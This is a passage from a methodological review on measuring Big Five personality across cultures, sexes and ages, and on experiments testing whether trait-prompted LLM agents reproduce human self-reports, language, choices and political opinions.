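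*The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a study that gave a short Big Five questionnaire to large, nearly representative samples from 19 countries. The questionnaire reached acceptable metric invariance in all of them, but not full scalar invariance. Researchers can therefore use such data to compare how strongly openness predicts conservatism in two countries, but not necessarily to tell which country is more open. In Burkina Faso, a questionnaire didn't reach scalar invariance even between a city and a rural area, and *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa* concludes that differences between the averages can't be interpreted.

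### The Tsimane of Bolivia

In some places even the configural level is doubtful. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues tested the Big Five among the Tsimane, who live by farming, fishing and hunting in the Bolivian Amazon. Their sample was 632 adults from 28 villages, who had on average 1.2 years of schooling. Earlier studies had relied mostly on students and literate city-dwellers.

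A Tsimane research assistant read out 43 BFI items in private interviews and used drawings to explain the five-point scale. The translators often had to paraphrase. The Tsimane language has no word for art, for instance, so the item on artistic interests asked about music, singing, storytelling and drawing. They dropped "has an active imagination" because people didn't understand it consistently.

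Among the Tsimane, items meant to measure the same trait did not correlate well with one another. Reliabilities (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from .31 for neuroticism to .69 for conscientiousness, compared with .77 to .84 in North America in the 56-nation study. When 34 people answered again about a year later, their two sets of trait scores correlated at only .43 on average. Gurven and colleagues also calculated congruence, which measures how closely the grouping of items matches that in an American sample. Identical groupings score 1, and researchers usually want at least .90. The Tsimane average was .62.

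The Tsimane's answers fitted two broad traits better than the Big Five. One combined sociability and kindness, and the other was mainly industriousness. High ratings for "reserved" tended to go with high ratings for "talkative", probably because the Tsimane understood "reserved" as "not boastful". *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* identifies a single general factor in Tsimane personality data.

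The answers were still informative, since people who seemed shy to the interviewer had tended to describe themselves as less extraverted (a correlation of −.58). But they had also rated themselves as less open (−.51), less agreeable (−.50) and less conscientious (−.43), so the scores didn't separate one trait from another.

Gurven and colleagues tried to rule out poor measurement. Correcting for yea-saying didn't help, and neither did looking only at people who had been to school or spoke Spanish. The schooling comparison is not a strong test, because even the most educated Tsimane live much like their neighbours. Removing the reversed items from the self-ratings raised the congruence from .62 to .76, still well below .90. When 430 people described their spouses, the congruence was only .56. *Dimensional models of personality disorders* mentions another failure to find the five traits, among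 the Ache of eastern Paraguay.

### Household surveys and websites in the same countries

*Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence that culture does not generally determine whether people have five traits. It compares 94,751 people from 29 surveys in 23 low- and middle-income countries, mostly interviewed face to face, with 198,356 people who took a personality test online in 14 of the same countries. Most of the comparisons use the same 15 items, three for each trait.

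| Data | Average congruence with the US | Data sets with all 15 items in the expected trait |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | .73 | 2 of 23 |
| Website | .90 | 10 of 14 |

The five traits appeared clearly in the answers of Colombian website users, with a congruence of .97, but less clearly in a Colombian survey, where the congruence was .72. Culture can't easily explain such a large gap within one country. The website users were young and highly educated, and they wanted to learn about their personality, so they may have been more willing and able to answer abstract questions about themselves.

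Education alone doesn't explain the difference. When Laajaj and colleagues kept only survey respondents with some higher education, the average congruence stayed at .73. The interviewer accounted for 5.3% of the variation in answers on average, and for up to 25% in some regions. Interviewers often work in different areas, so this could partly reflect real differences between the people they met. But interviewers still accounted for 9% in Kenya, where the researchers assigned them at random. In an experiment with 330 Colombian farmers, paper questionnaires did slightly better than interviews on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

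One assistant conducted all the self-rating interviews, so differences between interviewers can't explain the Tsimane results. The evidence doesn't show whether the Tsimane organise personality differently or have trouble with any questionnaire that asks people to describe themselves in general terms. Either way, Big Five scores from such data don't mean the same thing as scores from an American sample.

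Measuring a trait poorly can lead to wrong conclusions about behaviour. Conscientiousness predicts earnings in the United States, but it was not a statistically significant predictor of income in 10 of 14 countries. Laajaj and colleagues warn against concluding that hard work doesn't pay in those countries, because the items meant to measure conscientiousness were the ones most often grouped with other traits.

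### Beliefs about national character

Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues tested whether people are right about their compatriots' personalities in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (2005). They asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their culture on 30 scales, such as anxious versus calm. Each scale matched one facet of the NEO PI-R, so they could compare the descriptions with measured averages. These averages came from ratings of individuals by people who knew them well, available for 47 of the cultures, and from self-ratings, available for 30.

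Two students from the same culture agreed only modestly about what a typical member of their culture was like. But the average ratings from about 81 students per culture were very reliable, so students in each culture did share a view of its typical member.

The stereotypes were unrelated to the measured averages. Terracciano and colleagues calculated how well the stereotyped and measured profiles agreed across the 30 facets in each culture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When the measured profile came from ratings of individuals, agreement ranged from −.57 in England to .40 in Poland, with a median of zero. When it came from self-ratings, the median was −.02. Agreement was no better when they compared cultures one trait at a time.

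For example, Canadians consider the typical Canadian very agreeable, while Americans consider the typical American disagreeable. But when people rated individuals they knew, average agreeableness in the two countries differed by less than 0.1 SD. Across all the traits measured, the two countries' average profiles were positively correlated (.66), but their stereotypes were negatively correlated (−.53).

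The stereotypes also varied more between cultures than the measured traits did. The typical German-speaking Swiss was rated 28 points more conscientious than the typical Indonesian, on a scale where 10 points are one SD. The largest gap in measured conscientiousness between any two cultures was 8 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first SD measures variation in raters' opinions and the second measures variation in people's personalities. Even so, a modeller who used the stereotypes as trait scores would make nations differ far too much.

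Stereotypes about a group's personality may come from how its members talk. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* links stereotypes about Canadians and Americans to the words the two groups use on Twitter. A language model trained on such text could learn the stereotypes even if the two populations had identical personalities.

### Whether the stereotypes or the questionnaires are wrong

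Terracciano and colleagues test stereotypes against measured averages, which they treat as the truth. In *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) instead compared three measures of national conscientiousness with behaviour and demographic statistics that conscientiousness should predict. Beliefs about national character correlated strongly with these outcomes, but self-ratings and ratings by acquaintances did not. They conclude that questionnaires fail to measure differences in conscientiousness between nations.

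The same problem appears with wealth. Conscientious individuals tend to earn more and live longer than others in their country, but richer countries with longer life expectancy tend to have lower average conscientiousness, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine. In the 56-nation data, the correlation between average conscientiousness and national income was only −.21 and could be due to chance, but Schmitt and colleagues cite one of −.68 for the NEO.

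Heine and colleagues make a good case against the questionnaires, but a weaker one for the accuracy of the stereotypes. People who see that a country is rich and its trains are punctual may infer that its inhabitants are conscientious. Their beliefs would then correlate with wealth and punctuality even if they knew nothing about anyone's personality. Good schools, capital and working institutions also make a country rich, so wealth is a poor measure of its people's diligence. Heine and colleagues also tested only one of the five traits.

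Terracciano and colleagues had considered some of these objections. If raters in some cultures are harsher, they should be harsher about foreigners too. The researchers therefore also had everyone describe the typical American, and subtracted those ratings from the ratings of their compatriots. Agreement with the measured averages remained close to zero. The researchers also argue that the reference-group effect would make all national averages the same, whereas the averages differ systematically and agree across methods. This rules out people judging themselves entirely relative to their neighbours, but they may still do so partly. The remaining differences between countries would then be small, and answering habits could distort them.

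Neither stereotypes nor questionnaires are a trustworthy measure of national personality. Their results do not match, so at least one of them, and possibly both, must be wrong.

### Sex and age

Comparisons within a country avoid many of these problems, because women and men usually answer the same translation and share the same answering habits. In the earlier example, people halve the distance between their answers and the midpoint. Suppose that without this habit, women would average 4.1 and men 3.9, with an SD of 0.6 within each sex, so d would be 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. Halving changes the averages to 3.55 and 3.45 and the SD to 0.3, so d is still 0.33, even though the changed averages would distort a comparison with another country.

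Women score higher than men on neuroticism and agreeableness in most countries. Terracciano and colleagues add that women score higher on measures of warmth and men on measures of assertiveness, both in self-ratings and in ratings by others, and describe the differences as small. By the usual convention, d is small at about 0.2 and medium at about 0.5:

| d | Chance that a random woman scores higher than a random man | Share of variance that sex explains |
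|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 61% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 5.9% |

Trait differences between social groups are no larger than those between nations, but they are more useful as data because they are easier to measure and recur across methods and countries.

Stereotypes about the sexes are more accurate than stereotypes about nations, a contrast also drawn in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*. People in many countries think of women as warm and men as assertive, which fits the measured differences, though the beliefs may exaggerate them. According to *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations*, shared stereotypes are often fairly accurate, but those about national character and political groups are exceptions. Modellers should therefore be as careful when simulating a typical member of a political group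 as when simulating a typical member of a nation.

*Linking gender differences with gender equality* reviews studies in which personality differences between women and men tend to be larger in countries with greater gender equality. The agreeableness gap is larger there mainly because men score lower. The neuroticism gap didn't depend on equality.

Unreliable questionnaires could account for part of this pattern. Random error shrinks d by the same factor as it shrinks a correlation. In the 56-nation study, the reliability of the neuroticism scale was .82 in Western Europe but .63 in Africa, so a true d of 0.40 would be measured as 0.36 in Western Europe and 0.32 in Africa. Researchers should correct for this before they conclude that equality makes the sexes less alike.

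Age differences are also consistent in direction. College-age adults tend to score higher than older adults on openness, extraversion and neuroticism, and lower on conscientiousness. This roughly matches the stereotype of adventurous youth and dutiful middle age, but a simulation can still exaggerate the differences. In the standard personas of Bai and colleagues, for example, extraversion and openness declined much too steeply with age. Surveys that compare people of different ages at one time also can't separate the effects of ageing from generational differences. This limitation matters mainly for simulations in which agents grow old, rather than those of a single election.

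### Averages that are sound enough to use

| Group average | Suitable as data? | Condition or problem |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men in one country | Yes | Use figures from that country and questionnaire |
| Age groups in one country | Yes | Not as a forecast of how individuals will change |
| Nations with similar languages and samples | As a rough guide | Small differences may reflect age or education |
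| Nations across the world | No | Scalar invariance is usually missing |
| Trait scores from household surveys in poorer countries | Only after checking | The items must form the five traits in those data |
| Beliefs about the typical compatriot | No | Useful only for simulating what people believe |

Even with suitable group averages, simulated agents need to vary within each group. If every woman had the female average and every man the male average, a small difference between the sexes would become a complete separation.

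For nations, a modeller can include uncertainty instead of choosing a ranking. If 7% of the variance in openness lies between nations, then with openness in SDs:

openness = 0.26 × national draw + 0.96 × individual draw

The program draws one national value for each country and one individual value for each agent, all from a standard normal distribution. The modeller then repeats the simulation with new national values. If the main result appears only when Japan happens to score lower than Chile on openness, it depends on a difference that nobody has measured well.

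## Experiments on whether trait prompts change agents' behaviour

Telling an LLM agent that it has a certain personality reliably changes how it describes itself and usually changes how it talks. The effect on its choices ranges across experiments from almost none to more than three times the effect in people.

Researchers often treat self-description, language and choices as one test, but an agent can pass one and fail another. Suppose a prompt describes an agent as very agreeable:

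- Questionnaire: does the agent agree that it is "helpful and unselfish with others"?
- Language: do readers who haven't seen the prompt find its messages kind?
- Choices: does it give up more in a negotiation than other agents do, and is the difference about as large as between agreeable and other people?

Only the test of choices shows whether the agent can stand in for a person in a simulation of what people do.

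### Questionnaire answers

LLM agents pass questionnaire tests easily. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play real people with varied Big Five profiles. The agents' trait scores closely matched those people's scores, but their answers were more consistent with one another than the people's were, and the traits were more sharply separated. The imitation also became less robust as the roles became more complex.

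This consistency can be extreme, as data from Huang and colleagues show. Among the 438 people whose answers they used, the correlation between being envious and not being relaxed was only .24. Among GPT-4o agents whose prompts used a few adjectives to describe each trait as high or low, it was .96, so almost every envious agent was also tense. The correlation fell to .40 when the prompt included numbered answers to the whole questionnaire.

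Questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, which helps explain the consistency. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave the 44-item BFI to eight open models without assigning them a personality. They then rewrote the items to make the traits harder to recognise, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. The traits explained 49% of the variation in scores on the original items and 24% on the rewritten ones.

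Song and colleagues also compared the BFI with a measure closer to ordinary use. They gave the models everyday questions and personal dilemmas, each with several ready-written replies. People had already rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, which showed which replies appealed to, for example, agreeable people. Song and colleagues could then calculate how likely each model was to produce those replies. The rankings of a model's five traits by this measure and by the BFI had an average correlation of only .26, compared with .77 between two versions of the BFI. The correlations for individual models ranged from −.50 to .90 and are very unreliable because each is based on just five traits, but the difference between the averages was statistically significant.

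### The default personality of a language model

After a language model has learned to continue text, instruction tuning trains it to follow requests helpfully and safely. This also gives the model a default personality, at least on self-report questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small open models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, with no clear change in extraversion or conscientiousness. Their scores also varied less between runs on every trait except agreeableness.

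Tuning also made the relationships between traits more like those in people. In the tuned models, higher neuroticism was associated with poorer self-regulation (control over one's own behaviour), as it is in people. The untuned models showed no reliable link between the two.

An agent whose prompt mentions only extraversion will probably also present itself as open, kind and calm, as other tuned models do, rather than as average on the other four traits.

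A tuned model does not necessarily behave as pleasantly as it describes itself. Across four pairs of tuned and untuned models, Song and colleagues found that tuning raised questionnaire scores for prosocial qualities in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the test with everyday questions, the corresponding scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five.

### Traits in the agents' language

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each agent had either no specified personality or a high level of one trait. It played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there, and the prompt asked for an emotional style, a rational style or neither. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the agent's personality from what the agent said in the conversation.

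The table shows how much of the variation in these ratings each part of the prompt accounted for, across 1,080 English conversations. (The statistic is ω², or omega squared.)

| Perceived trait | Trait prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

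Style accounted for about six times as much of the variation in perceived conscientiousness as the trait prompt did, because agents with a rational style seemed conscientious and those with an emotional style often didn't. The prompt for agreeableness may have had little effect because GPT-5.2 already sounds agreeable by default. The prompt for neuroticism had too strong an effect. In casual chat, every agent given it got the highest possible neuroticism rating, whatever its style, although real people who score high on neuroticism don't sound extremely anxious in every conversation.

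The role also matters for simulations where agents have jobs. Agents with different traits sounded much alike as salespeople, except for the neurotic ones. The results in Japanese were broadly similar.

A language model's ratings may differ from those of another model or of human readers. When Nagao and colleagues had a second model rate the English conversations, the two models' ratings correlated at .90 for neuroticism but only .50 for agreeableness. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. On a factor called responsiveness, the models' self-ratings correlated at .53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings of the same texts, so the self-ratings would have seemed fairly accurate if only LLMs had judged the texts.

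Training a model on text labelled by personality does not always help. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, on forum posts and everyday dialogues. They used the popular Myers-Briggs scheme instead of the Big Five. It sorts people into 16 types by four either/or distinctions. Three LLM judges then guessed the speakers' types from new conversations, such as two colleagues discussing who should lead a meeting.

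The judges did better with the original models. For Ministral-8B, they correctly told introverts from extraverts 60% of the time before training and about 45% afterwards, when guessing would give 50%. However, the judges often disagreed, and a computer program had supplied the personality labels for the dialogues. One generated speaker went from sharp criticism to "Love you lots!", and Krabbe and Shi suspect that forum posts are the wrong material for such conversations.

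This is weaker evidence against training than it may seem, because the BIG5-CHAT expert models, which were trained on posts with measured trait scores, did better than prompted models.

### Choices that hardly changed

Han and colleagues also tested whether a model's questionnaire answers predict what it does. They used 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, on five tasks:

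| Behaviour | Task |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones cost them |
| Stereotyping | Match names typical of two social groups with good or bad words |
| Honesty about knowledge | State a level of confidence that fits the accuracy of one's answers |
| Consistency on reflection | Give a similar level of confidence when reviewing an answer |
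| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after a user disagrees |

About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance.

The largest models matched the direction of the human links more often. Counting all links, significant or not, 64% ran in the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3-235B's result was clearly better than chance.

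In this part of the study, the models had no assigned personality. Each model repeated the questionnaire and the tasks 27 times, with small changes in the general instructions and in the randomness of its answers. This tests whether a model's behaviour in the tasks varies with its questionnaire answers from one run to the next, so it is weak evidence about how an agent described as an extravert differs from one described as an introvert.

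A second experiment did use trait prompts. Han and colleagues gave some agents an agreeable persona and tried to tell from each agent's answers whether it had the persona. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, and the one for sycophancy was 0.03. These are logistic coefficients, so they don't show how many points the prompt added to a score. They show how much a score reveals about the prompt:

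change in odds for a score one SD higher = e^coefficient

For agreeableness, this is e^3.95, or about 52. If an agent were equally likely to have the persona or not, scoring one SD higher on the agreeableness questionnaire would raise the probability that it had the persona from 50% to 98%. A sycophancy score one SD higher, which means the agent gave in to users more often, would raise it only to about 51%.

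Two other ways of writing the prompt gave similar results, although one produced a small, significant effect on sycophancy. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed how agents described themselves but not how much risk they took.

These are only two combinations of persona and behaviour, and the agreeable one is open to question. Agreeable people need not be submissive, so a kind agent that politely sticks to its opinion on a moral dilemma may still be in character.

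### A newer test with more specific questions

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick. They made the test easier by putting the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers.

The Big Five scores didn't predict behaviour. Of 88 combinations of a model, a task and a trait, three were statistically significant, fewer than the about four that chance alone would produce, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

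Links between traits and specific behaviours are also weak in people. Kocielnik and colleagues note that the correlations rarely exceed .20. Each combination had about 54 observations, and a sample of that size would detect a correlation of .20 only about 30% of the time. But if all the true correlations had been that strong, about 27 of the 88 should have been significant, so small samples don't explain the result.

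Questions about the task itself predicted behaviour much better. Kocielnik and colleagues asked the model whether it intended to turn over the cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was generally cautious. Across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, such answers correlated with behaviour at .40 on average, about as strongly as intentions do in people.

Much of this agreement depended on the model's questionnaire answers being in the same conversation as the task. When the two were in separate conversations, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy. The models' sycophancy was not consistent between conversations, so there was no stable tendency for a questionnaire to predict. Persona prompts made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

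*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) cites comparisons that show similar gaps between models' stated values and their decisions, and between the morals they endorse and how they act.

### Choices that changed more than in people

Huang and colleagues found much stronger effects. They asked 276 students at a Canadian university to rate what they would do in ten situations on a scale from 1 to 10. Five involved risks, such as making a large investment or confessing romantic feelings to a friend. The other five involved a conflict between rules and empathy, such as when a friend cheats in a quiz. They then created an agent to match each student's personality, using several models and prompt formats.

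The table shows how many SDs an answer changes when a trait rises by one SD and the other traits stay the same. All the agents used GPT-4o.

| Trait and choice | Students | High/low with adjectives | Questionnaire answers as sentences | Questionnaire answers as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, taking risks | .14 | .39 | .32 | −.07 |
| Extraversion, taking risks | .24 | .50 | .81 | .10 |
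| Neuroticism, taking risks | −.19 | −.21 | −.41 | −.13 |
| Conscientiousness, following rules | .21 | .31 | .57 | −.13 |
| Neuroticism, following rules | −.15 | −.32 | −.31 | .22 |

When the prompt uses complete sentences, all five effects go in the same direction as the students', but they are two to more than three times as strong. Part of the difference arises because the table measures each group in its own SDs, and the agents' answers varied less than the students'. But even if the agents' SD had been only half the students', extraversion would have moved the agents' answers by about 0.4 of a student SD, compared with 0.24 among the students.

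Huang and colleagues prefer the sentence format because it most reliably reproduced which traits mattered. The case for it is less clear if the strength of the effects also matters. The cruder high/low prompts came closer to the strength of the students' effects on three of the five links, probably because they discard much of the information about each person's traits.

The numbered format shows most clearly why a questionnaire test isn't enough. GPT-4o agents' answers on a second questionnaire had an average correlation of .91 with the scores in these prompts, yet three of the five links in the table have the wrong sign. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model has to turn the numbers into descriptions before applying them to a decision.

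These are also answers about imaginary situations. The students might not act as they said they would, so the experiment compares agents with people's stated intentions.

### Cooperation and disputes

In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) had a hundred agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash move around a two-dimensional space and repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Two players who cooperated each earned 1 point, and two who defected each lost 1. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the other lost 2. Each agent had five trait scores between 0 and 1.

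When agents could remember one encounter with each neighbour, agreeableness correlated at .55 with cooperation, and extraversion at .58 with the distance agents moved. Earlier experiments with people had also found that agreeable players formed clusters and extraverted players moved more. But neurotic people often switched between cooperating and defecting, while neurotic agents moved away from others and switched slightly less than average.

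The correlation of .55 is large, but it is based on 500 rounds per agent, and averaging over many decisions removes much of the chance variation that weakens correlations with a single choice. The prompt also required agents to explain each decision in terms of their personality, which probably encouraged them to act in character.

Assigning personalities changed the whole population's behaviour:

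| Remembered encounters with each neighbour | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Hishiki and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemini's tendency to cooperate by default. Nearly all agents without trait scores behaved like the same cooperative character. When agents were given scores, a few disagreeable or anxious ones defected, others remembered it, and distrust spread. A modest change in individual agents can therefore have a large effect on the group, so researchers need to compare both the overall results and the correlations in a simulation with those found in people.

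Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), compared agents with people role-playing an angry dispute. A buyer and a seller argue about a basketball jersey bought online for a sick nephew, and can settle on a refund, apologies and the removal of bad reviews. The human data came from 248 conversations. The agents used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had trait profiles drawn from the human distribution.

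No trait predicted how good a deal people got, but agreeable agents got worse deals in all three models. The experiment's design may partly explain the agents' result, because Kwon and colleagues made apologies more important to agreeable agents, and the score depends on what each agent considers important.

Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and people facing a neurotic partner were more likely to accept one. None of the models reproduced this pattern. Kwon and colleagues conclude that neuroticism matters most in people, while extraversion and agreeableness matter most in the models. Their conclusion fits the results on accepted offers better than those on arguments, because extraversion and openness also predicted some of the tactics people used.

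The choice of model had more effect than the traits on how quickly disputes escalated. People responded to a non-hostile message with a threat or an appeal to their rights 23% of the time. The figure was 11% for Claude, 17% for Gemini and 42% for GPT-4o mini, with little variation between personalities.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they used different types of task. "Agreeable" suggests cooperating, and "outgoing" suggests taking up an extreme sport, so an agent can act out the description directly. The trait descriptions have no such everyday association with how many cards to turn over. The experiments also tested different traits, so Han and colleagues' finding that self-regulation prompts had no effect on risk-taking doesn't contradict the large effect of extraversion that Huang and colleagues found.

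Prompts that describe the relevant behaviour have stronger and more precise effects than Big Five prompts. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares several ways of making agents more or less willing to take risks. Big Five statements moved the agents' estimated attitude to risk between 0.07 and 0.92, while personas written for the task moved it between 0 and 1.35. The Big Five statements also had the unwanted side effect of changing how the agents learned. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) matches agents to individual people who had played economic games. Agreeableness was the best single trait for matching them, but four economic traits together gave a slightly better match than the full Big Five.

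Numbers in a prompt can be effective. Gemini responded strongly to five scores labelled with trait names, while GPT-4o did badly with 60 numbered questionnaire answers. The two experiments used different models, but the cooperation prompt given to Gemini also explained that 0.5 was the human average and needed much less interpretation.

Small models may ignore an assigned trait when they act. Larger and newer models follow personality descriptions more closely, but a large model may go too far and base almost everything it does on the trait. Larger models aren't always consistent, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fairly well in *The Personality Illusion*, but in the follow-up its stated intentions tended to predict the opposite behaviour.

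Safety training can override the persona or limit its effect. When deciding how to deal with a friend's cheating, GPT-4o agents with sentence prompts favoured the rule-following answer by 3.1 points more than the students did on the ten-point scale. Conscientious agents still scored higher than careless ones, so the correlation resembled the human one even though nearly all the agents were too strict. Researchers would miss this error if they checked only correlations, though averages alone could hide an exaggerated effect of a trait.

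Li and colleagues pointed out that a questionnaire can repeat the prompt's own wording. A stricter test puts the agent in situations that don't mention the trait, doesn't ask it to refer to its personality, and compares the size of the effect with data from people in the same situations.

The age of the models also limits what one can conclude:

| Study | Type of test | Newest model and its release |
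|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Questionnaire | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Krabbe and Shi | Language | Ministral-8B, October 2024 |
| Huang and colleagues | Questionnaire and stated choices | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
| Hishiki and colleagues | Choices | Gemini 2.0 Flash, early 2025 |
| Kwon and colleagues | Language and choices | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 |
| Han and colleagues | Questionnaire and choices | Qwen3-235B, April 2025 |
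| Kocielnik and colleagues | Questionnaire and choices | Claude 4.5 Haiku, October 2025 |
| Nagao and colleagues | Language | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |

None of these models came out in 2026, and the newest was given only a language test. Modellers who use a current model should therefore compare its choices with people's choices before relying on trait prompts.

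## Simulated political opinions compared with real ones

Real people with the same profile often disagree about politics, but simulated people disagree much less because the persona determines their answers too tightly. The best evidence for this comes from personas that listed personal values instead of Big Five traits. Fewer studies use real trait scores, and they test the link between traits and political opinions less directly.

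### Copies of 14,000 Europeans

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) simulated 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona prompt listed 31 facts that the respondent had reported: country, nine details such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about following rules or being rich. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions that the respondent had also answered, on subjects such as immigration, income inequality, trust and climate change. Each question went into a separate conversation, so the models couldn't adjust an answer to fit earlier ones.

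Each simulated agent is a copy of a real person, so the same statistical method can predict both sets of answers from the same 31 facts. Because the profiles are identical, any difference in predictability must come from how the answers were produced.

Suchecki and Florès express the result in units of the variance in people's answers:

persona-driven variance = R² × variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers

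R² is the share of the variance in a set of answers that the 31 facts predict. For interest in politics, Gemini's answers had an R² of 0.44 but only 0.23 times the variance of people's answers. The persona-driven variance was therefore 0.44 × 0.23 = 0.10 times the variance of people's answers. The table shows averages over all 15 questions.

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
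| R² | .192 | .695 | .731 |
| Persona-driven variance, in human units | .192 | .617 | .468 |
| Remaining variance, in human units | .808 | .255 | .147 |

Among people with the same profile, answers have a standard deviation (SD) of about √0.808 = 0.90, only slightly less than the SD of 1 for everyone. Among GPT-5-mini's copies with the same profile, the SD is about √0.147 = 0.38.

Careless or inconsistent answers from people can't explain the gap. Even if random error made up half of the variance in people's answers, the 31 facts would predict only 0.192/0.5 = 38% of the remaining variance. Asking the model repeatedly doesn't produce the missing variation either. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain.

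### Best guesses and exaggerated differences

A language model might answer every question with its best estimate of how a person with the given profile would answer. If each estimate equalled the average answer of real people with that profile, the persona would predict the simulated answers completely, and R² would be 1. But the persona-driven variance would still be .192, because the estimates would differ between profiles only as much as the real averages do.

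The actual figures are 3.2 times as high for Gemini and 2.4 times as high for GPT-5-mini. So besides leaving out individual differences, the models exaggerate the differences between people with different profiles, by a factor of about 1.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for GPT-5-mini (the square roots of 3.2 and 2.4). The most extreme case is the question of whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, where the persona-driven variance was 1.22 in both models, more than the entire variance in people's answers.

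Some of these differences between profiles don't exist in people. If Gemini had only exaggerated real differences, its answers would have correlated at about .83 (the square root of .695) with the average answers Suchecki and Florès estimated for each profile, but the correlation was .59.

The models also predicted individuals' answers poorly. Gemini's answers correlated at .28 with those of the person it was simulating, and GPT-5-mini's at .26. A simple regression on the same 31 facts reached about .44, although it had the advantage of being fitted to other respondents' answers.

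The models also got average opinions wrong, typically by 0.44 SD for Gemini and 0.50 SD for GPT-5-mini. Both made simulated respondents too supportive of redistribution and too interested in politics. One real respondent in five was "not at all interested" in politics, compared with one simulated respondent in a thousand. The link between personality traits and economic attitudes can depend on political interest, so a simulated public in which almost everyone is interested may misrepresent that link.

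### Five dimensions instead of ten

Knowing someone's view of immigration gives only a rough idea of how religious they are or whether they trust strangers. To measure how freely such answers vary, Suchecki and Florès used the participation ratio, an estimate of the number of independent dimensions in a set of answers. For k questions, it can be written as

participation ratio = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average r²)

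where the average covers the squared correlations between all pairs of different questions. With 15 questions, the ratio is 15 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if every answer follows from every other.

The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The formula gives a typical correlation between two answers (the square root of the average r²) of about .20 for people, .38 for Gemini and .36 for GPT-5-mini. A simulated population of this kind has too few people with unusual combinations of views, such as strict traditionalists who welcome immigrants, and campaigns often want to find those people.

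### From values to traits

Suchecki and Florès also divided the predictable part of each answer among the 31 facts, using the Shapley method that Buser applied to Dutch voters. The models relied heavily on whichever value most resembled the question:

| Question | Closest value in the prompt | Share in people | Share in Gemini | Share in GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility for climate change | Caring for nature | 25% | 54% | 62% |
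| Government should reduce income differences | Equal treatment and opportunities | 14% | 48% | 67% |

Country was the best predictor of people's answers to both questions, though it has no obvious connection with the questions' wording. Averaged over all 15 questions, country accounted for 32% of the predictable part of people's answers but only 9% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's.

The personas contained no Big Five scores, so applying these results to traits is an inference. Values are closer to political opinions than traits are, and words like "talkative" or "tidy" may give a model much less information about an agent's politics. Trait prompts could therefore produce weaker over-determination. But some adjective lists describe an agent high in openness as "socially progressive", which gives the model the same sort of hint as a value about equality.

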